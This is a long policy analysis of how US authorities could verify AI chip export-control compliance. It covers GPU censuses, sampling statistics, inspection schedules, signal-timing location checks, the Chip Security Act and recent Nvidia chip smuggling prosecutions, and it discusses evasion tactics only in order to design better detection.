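Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle most of these questions, but a statement that every chip is accounted for would add little to what Nvidia said in 2025. Megaspeed is paying the law firm, and clients can usually decide whether to release their lawyers' findings. The census therefore needs to produce records that others can check.

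| What the census should record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The serial number and model of every accelerator received by all seven listed companies | The true total, and whether 136,000 includes duplicates |
| The seller and delivery date for each one | Whether the November 2025 batch was new |
| The building where inspectors saw it, and the date | How many chips were in warehouses |
| The buyer and the papers for each chip that has left | Whether resales were lawful |
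| The method of the sample and every failed check | Whether the list is reliable |

Publishing 136,000 serial numbers would be a mistake, because forgers could print them on labels. Megaspeed could give the full list to BIS and publish only the totals for each model and site. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code computed from the file. If anyone later changed even one serial number, the list would no longer match the published code.

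Someone other than Megaspeed or its lawyers should choose the sample. BIS could draw serial numbers from the sellers' records and ask to see those chips, with attestation to confirm that each is genuine. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, a random sample of seven serial numbers would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. A sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of about 1,360 chips.

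The larger sample would also give a reasonable estimate of a large loss. If Megaspeed could not produce 110 of the 300 chips, the total number missing would probably be between 42,000 and 57,000. A few weeks of inspection could answer a question that has been open since 2024. Getting the serial numbers from Aivres and the other sellers is the difficult part, and BIS can demand records from an American subsidiary much more easily than Singapore's police can.

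Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could also confirm the census for running chips, but not for boxed ones. Since November 30, 2026, Nvidia has required cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which helps them prove the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). American companies now need a license to sell Megaspeed software as well as hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*), so Nvidia may need permission before Megaspeed can use the tool, and BIS should grant it if so.

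### From a count of chips to a limit on computing power

A reconciled count can also test a claim about how much computing a company has done. Each chip has a maximum speed, so a given number of chips can perform only so many operations in a given time:

Maximum operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training AI models. This is the "dense" rate, which excludes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so for 10,000 H100s:

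10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 operations

If a company claims to have done 2 × 10^26 dense 16-bit operations on those chips in 90 days, the claim is false. A claim of 3 × 10^25 could be true, but the count does not confirm it. Real training runs stay well below the peak because chips wait for data and sometimes fail. At an assumed 40 percent of the peak, the same chips would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

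The maximum number of operations depends on the number format. An H100 can do 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, which raises the maximum to about 1.5 × 10^26, so a claim should include the format. Delivery dates also affect the maximum. If 4,000 of the 10,000 chips arrived halfway through the 90 days, the 16-bit maximum drops to about 6.2 × 10^25.

The calculation gives a maximum only for the chips that were counted. A company that wants to appear smaller, perhaps to stay under a legal threshold, could leave some chips off its list or rent others elsewhere. An unexplained gap between the count and the purchase or import records can make the maximum almost useless. If 50,000 missing chips were only as fast as H100s, they could perform up to 3.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, five times the maximum for the 10,000 chips in the example.

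Even a perfect count does not show how the chips were used. The inspectors would have recorded the same serial numbers whether the 10,000 chips had been training one large model for the 90 days or had been switched off.

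## Checking between visits

A physical count is accurate only for the day inspectors make it. The owner can start moving servers out the next day, and inspectors may not return for a year.

### Data centers reportedly taken apart after inspection

In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that smugglers had set up data centers in Southeast Asia, let suppliers inspect the hardware, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China for the AI company DeepSeek. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" sites and called the idea "far-fetched," but said it would follow up any tip.

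Nobody appears to have confirmed the story publicly. The Super Micro indictment describes a different trick, in which inspectors saw replicas after the real servers were gone. Jensen Huang's admission to senators about smuggling was more general, and Mollman reports that Huang still maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls.

The scheme is economically plausible. The 1,250 servers at the example site in Malaysia would be worth more than $300 million, while renting 18 megawatts of data center space for three months would cost about $8 million, assuming $150 per kilowatt a month. If two people need half an hour to remove and pack a server, five pairs could empty the building in about three working weeks. It would be harder to find a landlord who could supply that much power and to keep everyone involved quiet.

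### How long a loss can go unnoticed

Suppose inspectors visit every T days, and each visit detects a given loss with probability p. If the loss happens at a random time, the next visit is half an interval away on average. Each visit that misses the loss adds a whole interval, and on average 1/p − 1 visits miss it. This gives:

Average days until detection = T × (1/p − 1/2)

If inspectors visit twice a year and check 294 serial numbers each time, a loss of 100 chips at the 10,000-chip site would go unnoticed for about 100 days on average. Each visit has only a 26 percent chance of detecting a loss of ten chips, so a loss of that size would go unnoticed for about 20 months on average.

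If visits come exactly every six months, an owner who wants to divert chips can remove them the day after one and have nearly six months to sell them. Random dates eliminate that guaranteed period, but they leave some long gaps between visits. The table compares three schedules that each average two visits a year, assuming the owner removes chips the day after a visit.

| Schedule | Inspectors return within 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
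|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Same chance of a visit every day | 15% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Random date within a year of the last visit | 8% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The second schedule seems best against the reported scheme because it has the highest chance of catching people while they are still loading trucks. But it leaves a one-in-seven chance that nobody visits for a year. BIS could remove that risk by requiring a visit whenever a year has passed without one, which would raise the average to about 2.3 visits a year.

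The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, now before Congress, refers only to "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) points this out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and argues that visits must be random or at very short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the point is sound, and the Commerce Department could deal with it in its regulations.

Not every return visit has to be a full count. If half the chips are gone, checking five random serial numbers has a 97 percent chance of revealing it. An inspector could do that in about an hour, while checking a sample of 300 takes about 90 inspector-hours. BIS might briefly revisit one in four newly inspected sites, without notice, within two months. These visits would still require a lot of travel, which is the main reason to want remote checks.

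### Cameras and video walkthroughs

Fixed cameras let an inspector watch the site remotely. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system in which each camera has a cryptographic certificate that identifies it and stamps its pictures with the time and location. The inspector controls the encrypted video stream. Each camera is also in view of at least one other, which records anyone who covers or moves it.

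Arms control has precedents for monitoring between visits. The IAEA keeps surveillance cameras at nuclear sites in housings that show whether anyone has opened them, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. Nuclear inspectors also have a system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a forger would have to fool both kinds of sensor at once. The system raises an alarm when something crosses an invisible boundary around the guarded items.

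Good camera coverage can show that no racks have left a room since the last visit, but not what is inside the servers or anything about chips that were never in the room. Someone could also replace the live feed with realistic fake video generated in real time. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best alternative they found records time and location in the way they want.

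Cameras would probably be more useful at the loading docks and exits than at the racks. There are far fewer doors than racks, and the inspector would only have to ask about crates that leave. Customers in the building would also have less reason to object.

A video walkthrough needs no permanent equipment. On the agreed day, an employee carries a camera through the site while the auditor gives directions over a video call. The auditor might ask to see the street entrance, then a particular row, then the serial number on the fourth server in a rack. To test whether the video is live, the auditor can ask the employee to hold up an unpredictable code. Afterward, the auditor compares the serial numbers and layout with the company's records.

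A video walkthrough can show that the listed servers are probably in a building that looks like the right one. But replicas that might fool an inspector in person would be even more convincing on video, and the auditor can't weigh a server remotely. Combining the video with attestation, the chip's cryptographic proof of identity, makes the check stronger. An employee unplugs a server's network cables on camera, and the auditor checks that its eight chips stop replying at that moment. This would be difficult to stage for servers chosen on the spot.

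Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods as moderately effective, but CSET, the Georgetown research center, concludes that video inspections are not secure enough to rely on. The difference matters little for routine use, because neither group would let a good video replace every visit. A video walkthrough is most useful for settling small questions quickly, such as why a row of servers has gone offline.

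### Seals

After a count, inspectors can place numbered seals across rack doors, or between a server and its rail, and photograph them. If a seal still matches its photograph at the next visit or walkthrough, the server has probably not been moved. Seals are cheaper than cameras but give no warning when someone breaks them.

Someone could lift a seal with heat or solvent, or copy it. A seal with a random pattern, such as glitter set in resin, is much harder to copy than a printed number. Inspectors also have to expect some broken seals even where no one has cheated, since technicians will open some servers for repairs. The owner can keep spare seals and log the old number, the new number and the reason for each replacement.

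These repairs make seals a nuisance in a running data center. Seals are much more useful in a warehouse, where nobody has a reason to open a carton until it leaves. An inspector who has opened and checked 66 cartons can seal all of them and ask to see some of the seals by video a month later.

### Calling chips back at random

Instead of sending an inspector to the chips, BIS could have owners send it a few chips. Fist and Grunewald proposed this in their 2023 CNAS paper, and Avellar and Grunewald describe how it could work now:

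1. BIS draws serial numbers at random from a registry of who owns which chip.
2. It orders the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office.
3. The owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship them, using an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL.
4. Trained staff compare the chips with the export records, look for swapped labels or replicas, and send the chips back.

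A late or missing chip leads to an investigation or an inspection. BIS could lend owners replacement chips from a reserve stock in the meantime.

The deadline limits how far away the chip can be. Someone would have to remove a chip in a Chinese data center from its server, take it across at least one border and get it to the carrier in time. This is possible for one module, which a courier could carry in a suitcase on the flight of about four hours from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, but bringing back 20 at once would be much harder. The carrier's record of where it collected the parcel is further evidence of location. A successful return therefore shows that the chip was within reach of the country, but not that it was in a particular building.

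Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections as highly effective, while CSET rejects them, again on security grounds. The two sources may disagree partly about what consulate staff can test. A relabeled chip will pass if staff only read the label, but staff with a test server can power the chip on for attestation, which gives better evidence about that chip than most inspectors get on site. Few consulates have such equipment or secure storage for it, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

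Data centers already swap out failed chips, but it seems too optimistic to expect that return requests would therefore place little burden on owners. When a chip fails, its machine has already stopped, but to meet a return request the owner has to stop a machine that works. In liquid-cooled racks, the owner might have to send a whole tray of four chips. Owners could tolerate this for a handful of chips a year, but they would not accept 294 requests at one site.

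Random returns are therefore a poor way to find small losses, but they would work well for detecting that a data center had been dismantled. If 90 percent of a site's chips had gone to China, two requests would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The method also works for chips in boxes, unlike most other remote checks.

### Timing a chip's reply

To check a chip's location by signal delay, a server at a known place, called a landmark, asks the chip for a signed attestation and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is no substitute because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

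The time gives a maximum distance. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber. Since the signal has to go both ways:

Maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

#### An example from Singapore

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so the chip can be at most 4 ÷ 2 × 200 = 400 kilometers away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no ordinary network reaches, the limit would be 600 kilometers. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

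Now suppose the reply takes 25 milliseconds. The chip could be up to 2,500 kilometers away, a range that includes Hainan but also most of Southeast Asia. It may still be in Johor, on a congested network or behind a slow firewall. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also makes it look farther away than it is. A slow reply is therefore a reason to measure again, perhaps from other landmarks, and not evidence of smuggling.

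The method works less well near China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, and a signal in fiber makes the round trip in about 1.5 milliseconds. A Vietnamese data center would need a landmark very close by and a fast connection to it before the result could rule out a location in China.

Even in good conditions, timing cannot identify a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to roughly a third of a millisecond. A chip could move to a competitor's data center in the next industrial park, or from Johor to Singapore, without a noticeable change in timing.

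#### How smugglers could defeat it

Delaying a reply makes a chip seem farther away, so it can hide a chip's true location but cannot make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia. Making a chip seem closer requires a faster route, which could defeat a cut-off based on ordinary internet speeds. If BIS accepted any reply within 40 milliseconds because that is normal for the region, a smuggler with a direct fiber line from Hainan could easily pass. A cut-off based on the speed of light does not have this weakness, but more chips that are where their owners say they are will fail it.

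An attacker who controlled a landmark could report false times. Someone might also copy a chip's secret key and let a computer near the landmark answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that a person with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. They propose recognizing each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

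Smugglers can more simply keep the chip from replying at all. A chip cannot reply if it is switched off, in a box, on a plane or disconnected from the internet by its owner. Stealing chips between the factory and the data center will not trigger an alarm, because those chips have never replied. BIS could reduce this gap by setting a deadline for a chip's first reply after delivery and by treating long silence as a problem in itself. It would then need the registry's list of chips to know which ones are silent.

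#### What it would cost

The equipment is cheap by the standards of the chip industry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a scheme based only on software would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who draw on the same research, put firmware development alone at under $1 million and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. The larger estimate seems safer for a system that has to work worldwide. Spread over a million chips, the landmark network would cost at most $12.50 per chip a year.

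Timing checks may not be cheaper than visits. The proposal for accredited auditors estimated that inspections would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, though that is probably too low. But timing checks can cover every connected chip every day, and covering another million chips would add little to the cost.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough comparison of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation (including signal timing and GPS) by whether the results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four standards.

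Feldgoise told Tavenner in October that the team had also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This is a strong result, but all the scenarios use the same model, so their number adds less certainty than it seems to. The result also doesn't imply that BIS should stop visiting sites. CSET recommends supplementing signal timing with physical inspections to investigate the leads, and warns that the limits of location checks have had too little attention.

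CSET expects the benefit to come from leads and from making smuggling harder, though Feldgoise acknowledges that nobody can predict how many smugglers this would deter. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that even an insecure system could warn BIS early and help it choose where to act. BIS has struggled to follow up on the bad results it already gets, so it would need more staff to make use of thousands of new alerts.

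CSET recommends making a single body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the system's servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's unpublished count at Megaspeed shows why a third-party operator matters.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

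Nvidia already has part of such a system. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for customers to monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

The new requirement for cloud companies outside the United States applies to "neoclouds," newer companies that rent out AI chips. Nvidia said in its announcement that its staff would continue to visit customers after delivery and that the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 136,000.

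According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which models are covered or what happens to a company that refuses. The software relies on attestation that reportedly works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. That would exclude older chips such as the H100, although Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of signal timing has already worked on H100s.

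Another weakness is that customers use the tool to prove their own compliance, so a dishonest cloud company could leave some servers out. BIS can prevent that only by comparing the chips listed in the software with the sellers' shipment records. The requirement also doesn't cover anyone who is not a neocloud, including the resellers and shell companies through which many diverted chips seem to pass.

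### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. An earlier draft, which the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August of that year, specifically required location verification.

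The newer wording gives Commerce more choice. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, statements by companies and signal timing. That flexibility is close to what CSET recommends for a trial period. It would also let Commerce accept the weakest option, a company's own statement that its chips are in place.

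As of December 5, 2026, the bill was not law, but senators were considering it as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip measures that committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If Congress passes the bill in December with the one-year deadline, the requirement might not apply until late 2027.

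#### Objections from industry and security critics

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's account of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for its newest chips, though the objection is stronger for older chips and smaller chipmakers.

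Other critics worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the features the act would require could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) says tracking is not yet viable and might do more harm than good. Nvidia has opposed "backdoors," "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips.

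In reply, *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill forbids such features. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. Nvidia could still add one, and a later law could require it. Foster already plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a license to operate.

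Any software that answers messages from outside can have bugs, so these checks could introduce a new vulnerability. The risk can be kept fairly small if the chip only signs a number and returns it, because the landmark then needs no access to the customer's data and cannot send commands. According to Transformer, the timing reveals neither an exact location nor the data on the chip. The records could still be sensitive because they would show how many chips each company has and when each chip is online, so an outside operator should keep them only as long as investigators need them.

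Foreign buyers may be harder to reassure than American ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location-tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chip (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator cited unnamed American experts and offered no public proof. A legal tracking requirement would make such claims more believable, and American companies could lose some sales as a result, though buyers who want Nvidia's best chips have few alternatives.

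### When a remote check should lead to a visit

One chip that stops reporting is little cause for concern. At a site with 10,000 chips, some fail every day, and an inspector who responded to each failure would have to be there constantly. A loss of 100 chips was a reasonable threshold for a count at that site, and it can also be the threshold for an alarm. The thresholds below are suggestions that BIS should adjust after a trial.

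| Risk | Best check between visits | When to send inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Owner dismantles a site after it passes | Signal timing and short, random return visits | 100 chips have been silent for a week |
| Thieves remove a few modules at a time | Signal timing, compared with the repair log | Silent chips exceed what the repairs explain |
| Servers disappear from a warehouse | Seals and random return requests | A seal is broken without explanation, or a requested chip is late |
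| A shipment never arrives | Carrier records and a deadline for first replies | No reply 60 days after delivery, and no warehouse that someone has checked |
| Owner moves servers to a nearby building | Seals and video walkthroughs | Staff cannot show a sealed server in its rack |

When an alarm goes off, the checker can ask for a video walkthrough the same day. If the owner shows a row of servers that is down for electrical work, that may be enough for the moment. If the owner refuses or the video is unconvincing, inspectors should arrive within days. Emptying the example site would take about three weeks, so inspectors who arrive in the first week could still find most of the servers there.

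Inspectors should visit some sites at random, even when no replies are missing. An owner who knows that only missing replies trigger a visit will work hard to keep the replies coming, perhaps by copying keys. A random visit is the only way to find out whether the replies come from the chips.

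## Diversion that a site count does not reach

Inspectors can count chips only at a site they know about. In many of the smuggling cases since 2023, the chips allegedly left the permitted route before they reached any site an inspector would have visited. A count could still have exposed some of these schemes, but only if someone had first asked the buyer where the chips would run.

### False buyers and shipping papers

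Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,300 chips.

Fox (2025), a BIS agent, gives the fullest account of the method in *Criminal Complaint*, in an affidavit supporting the charge against another defendant, Benlin Yuan. Yuan is president of a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing. Straw buyers allegedly told American sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand that would not require a license. One Houston company bought at least $60 million worth from a single seller. Some of its money came from China, and at least $1.5 million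 came directly from a logistics company in Hong Kong.

In a New Jersey warehouse, two men covered the Nvidia labels with stickers from a brand called SANDKYAN, which does not appear to exist. Labels on the boxes had their own serial numbers and QR codes and described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. Export filings for other shipments to an air freight facility near Toronto used similar descriptions. The filings stated that no license was required, and their export classification field was blank.

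BIS learned about the pallets on May 10, 2025, when agents interviewed a representative of the company that ran the warehouse. Two days later an undercover agent watched the relabeling, and BIS then took away about $30 million in equipment, including 91 baseboards for eight H200s each. The people waiting for the equipment thought the agent had stolen it and offered $1 million for its return. Before paying, they sent six people with a printed list to open every box. Their list and BIS's describe some of the equipment differently, but both total 179 items.

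An inspector who had visited that warehouse a week earlier would have found real chips in a country where anyone may own them. A visit to the Houston company would have been far more useful, because the company should have known where $60 million worth of hardware was. But a sale inside the United States needs no export license, so the buyer never had to file an application naming a site. Sellers could close this gap by asking every large buyer for an installation address and checking it within two months. A reseller would have to name its customer instead.

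Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that Hsu agreed to cooperate and faces up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge. There appears to be no public report of his sentence. Yuan and a third man, Fanyue Gong, had pleaded not guilty by March 2026, when The Wire China wrote about the case.

#### A real-estate firm in Florida

In Florida, the Justice Department charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally. Prosecutors allege that they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real-estate deal. Two shipments carried 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which allegedly included ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s.

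It is not clear how investigators first learned of the scheme, but the paperwork was odd enough to justify an inquiry. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that US Attorney Gregory Kehoe publicly asked why a Tampa realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand.

The immediate supplier was the wrong party to check on Janford, because one of the four defendants allegedly supplied the chips through his own electronics company in Alabama. Someone further up the chain, such as the manufacturer or BIS, would have had to do it. Random checks would probably have missed the loss. If all 400 chips had been on a list of a million, the CNAS program of 229 checks would have had only a 9 percent chance of drawing one of them. A visit to the supposed recipients in Malaysia and Thailand would have been much more likely to reveal the loss, since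 prosecutors say those were fronts too.

#### Freight forwarders as recipients

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang founded ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, shortly after the October 2022 controls took effect. They allegedly exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China before their arrest in August 2025. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX's payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than from any of these recipients, and included $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

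Investigators found the pattern by comparing export records, business records and company websites. They then searched the office and seized phones with messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia. A count at the forwarders' warehouses would have been hard to interpret because goods are supposed to leave a forwarder within days, and the inspector would have needed the next recipient's address. Comparing the name on the payment with the name on the shipping label is easier, and any bank or auditor with access to ALX's accounts could have done it.

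In a larger and more recent California case, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. The Justice Department accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly passed through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). An FBI official said Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government.

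The outcomes of the Florida and ALX cases are hard to establish. Geng and Yang entered no pleas at their first hearing. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the records of five American prosecutions, including these two, contain guilty pleas, judgments and a decision to exclude key evidence. It does not link most of those pleas and rulings to particular defendants, so the accusations in both cases are best read as allegations.

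### False statements to server makers

A site count is much more useful when the buyer has told the server maker who will use the machines and where. The inspector can then go to that address and ask to see them.

Singapore began investigating after an anonymous tip that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips had gone to Malaysia and perhaps on to another country. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 and a fourth person later. In July 2026 they added fraud and money laundering charges against the four people and charged four companies, according to Hsiao's *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (2026).

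A fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, was charged on November 13, 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the 41 charges concern 917 servers. Two companies where Shi was an executive, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired the servers from Aperia International, one of the four companies already charged. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from Aperia's fraud. He faces up to ten years in prison on each charge. No convictions have been reported in the case.

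If each server held eight accelerators, the 917 servers contained about 7,300 chips. The companies split them over 41 transactions averaging 22 servers each, and an order of that size would look ordinary. A maker that kept every serial number could have added up its deliveries to Aperia and asked to see a few of the machines. If Aperia had said it had sold them, the maker could have asked Superphi and NJ Global Financial to show them. Eventually, one of the companies would have had to show the servers or admit that it could not.

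EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. If the buyer had declared that all 130 were at one site, an inspector who asked to see four at random would have had a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes the inspector came after the 74 servers had left, since an earlier inspection would have found all 130.

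Sellers can sometimes stop a false order without a site visit. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes charges against Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English, who allegedly invented end users in Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a license for export to China. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. In a message about preparing convincing company documents, English allegedly wrote that he had faked his own weeks earlier. A seller who checks only a customer's website and financial records may therefore be relying on forgeries.

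### Seizures in transit

Chips in transit are not at any site, so customs officers are more likely than site inspectors to find them. On October 15, 2026, officers at Malaysia's main airport inspected a shipment in the free trade zone and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The shipper had declared them as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were in transit from one Asian country to another without the permit Malaysia has required since 2025.

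Officials connect the shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations. One of these was in June, when officers seized 72 servers at the same free trade zone. Customs has not named the country of origin or the destination. It has called in a Malaysian company that helped with the October shipment.

No count at a Malaysian data center could have detected the diversion of these servers, because nobody intended to install them in Malaysia. A count in the country of origin might have detected it if the servers had once been in a data center there. If they had come straight from a factory or a reseller, someone would have discovered they were missing only by asking the supposed buyer to show them.

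A false description hides such a shipment from anyone searching trade data for servers, but customs can check whether the declared value fits the description. The 30 servers were worth $12.2 million, or about $400,000 each, far more than ordinary electrical parts of the same weight. If the shipper also lies about the value, officers can still open any crate whose weight does not match its description.

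Customs officers can learn more from a seizure if they photograph the servers' serial numbers before anyone moves the equipment, then send the photos to the manufacturers. The manufacturers should be able to identify the servers' first buyers within a day or two. Officers could then ask those buyers about their other orders while the syndicate is still working out what went wrong.

### What Chinese purchase records show

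Researchers can also start with the organizations in China that have the chips. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts for other things. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry.

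Fifty-six chips would fill only seven ordinary AI servers, while hundreds of thousands of chips have probably reached China. The records are more useful as evidence of who is buying than of how many chips are bought. They show that some institutions with military links buy restricted chips in small numbers, through suppliers named in public documents. Large AI companies have more reason to keep their purchases out of such documents, so the 56 chips are unlikely to be typical of the market.

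If a contract gives only a model and a quantity, investigators need serial numbers to learn where the supplier got the chips.

### Tracing a chip back to its original sale

The clearest public example of diversion so far involves the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. On November 30, 2026, it said it had traced the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). One of the machines was a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators. Gigabyte says it does not know how the equipment got to Shanghai (CNA, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026).

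The rack became known through Chinese financing records that list it as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). The rack was reportedly in a data center linked to Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed.

The match does not yet prove that the rack is in China. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was the one it had shipped. A borrower could have copied the serial number of a rack in Malaysia to get a loan against equipment it did not have. An inspector could test this by asking the Malaysian customer to show the rack and having its chips attest to their identity. The Shanghai record is false if the rack is in Malaysia, and probably right if it is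 missing.

A routine count might also have caught this case. Gigabyte says it shipped the racks under an export license, so the application should have named the recipient and an address. If the rack had already left by early 2026, a visit then could have found it missing months before the loan records became public.

#### What each kind of evidence reveals

Investigators can find serial numbers on seized hardware, in documents and in dealers' advertising photographs. These sources differ in how much they prove.

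| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label on seized hardware | The model and the maker's first customer | Someone may have replaced the label |
| Serial number stored in a seized module | The same, even after relabeling | Someone may have rewritten it, though this is harder |
| Invoice or shipping paper left in a box | A recent seller and the stated destination | It may belong to a different shipment |
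| Loan or purchase record in China | The present holder and the city | The holder may have copied the number |
| Photograph in an advertisement | That a dealer claims to have the chip | The dealer may have reused an old photograph |

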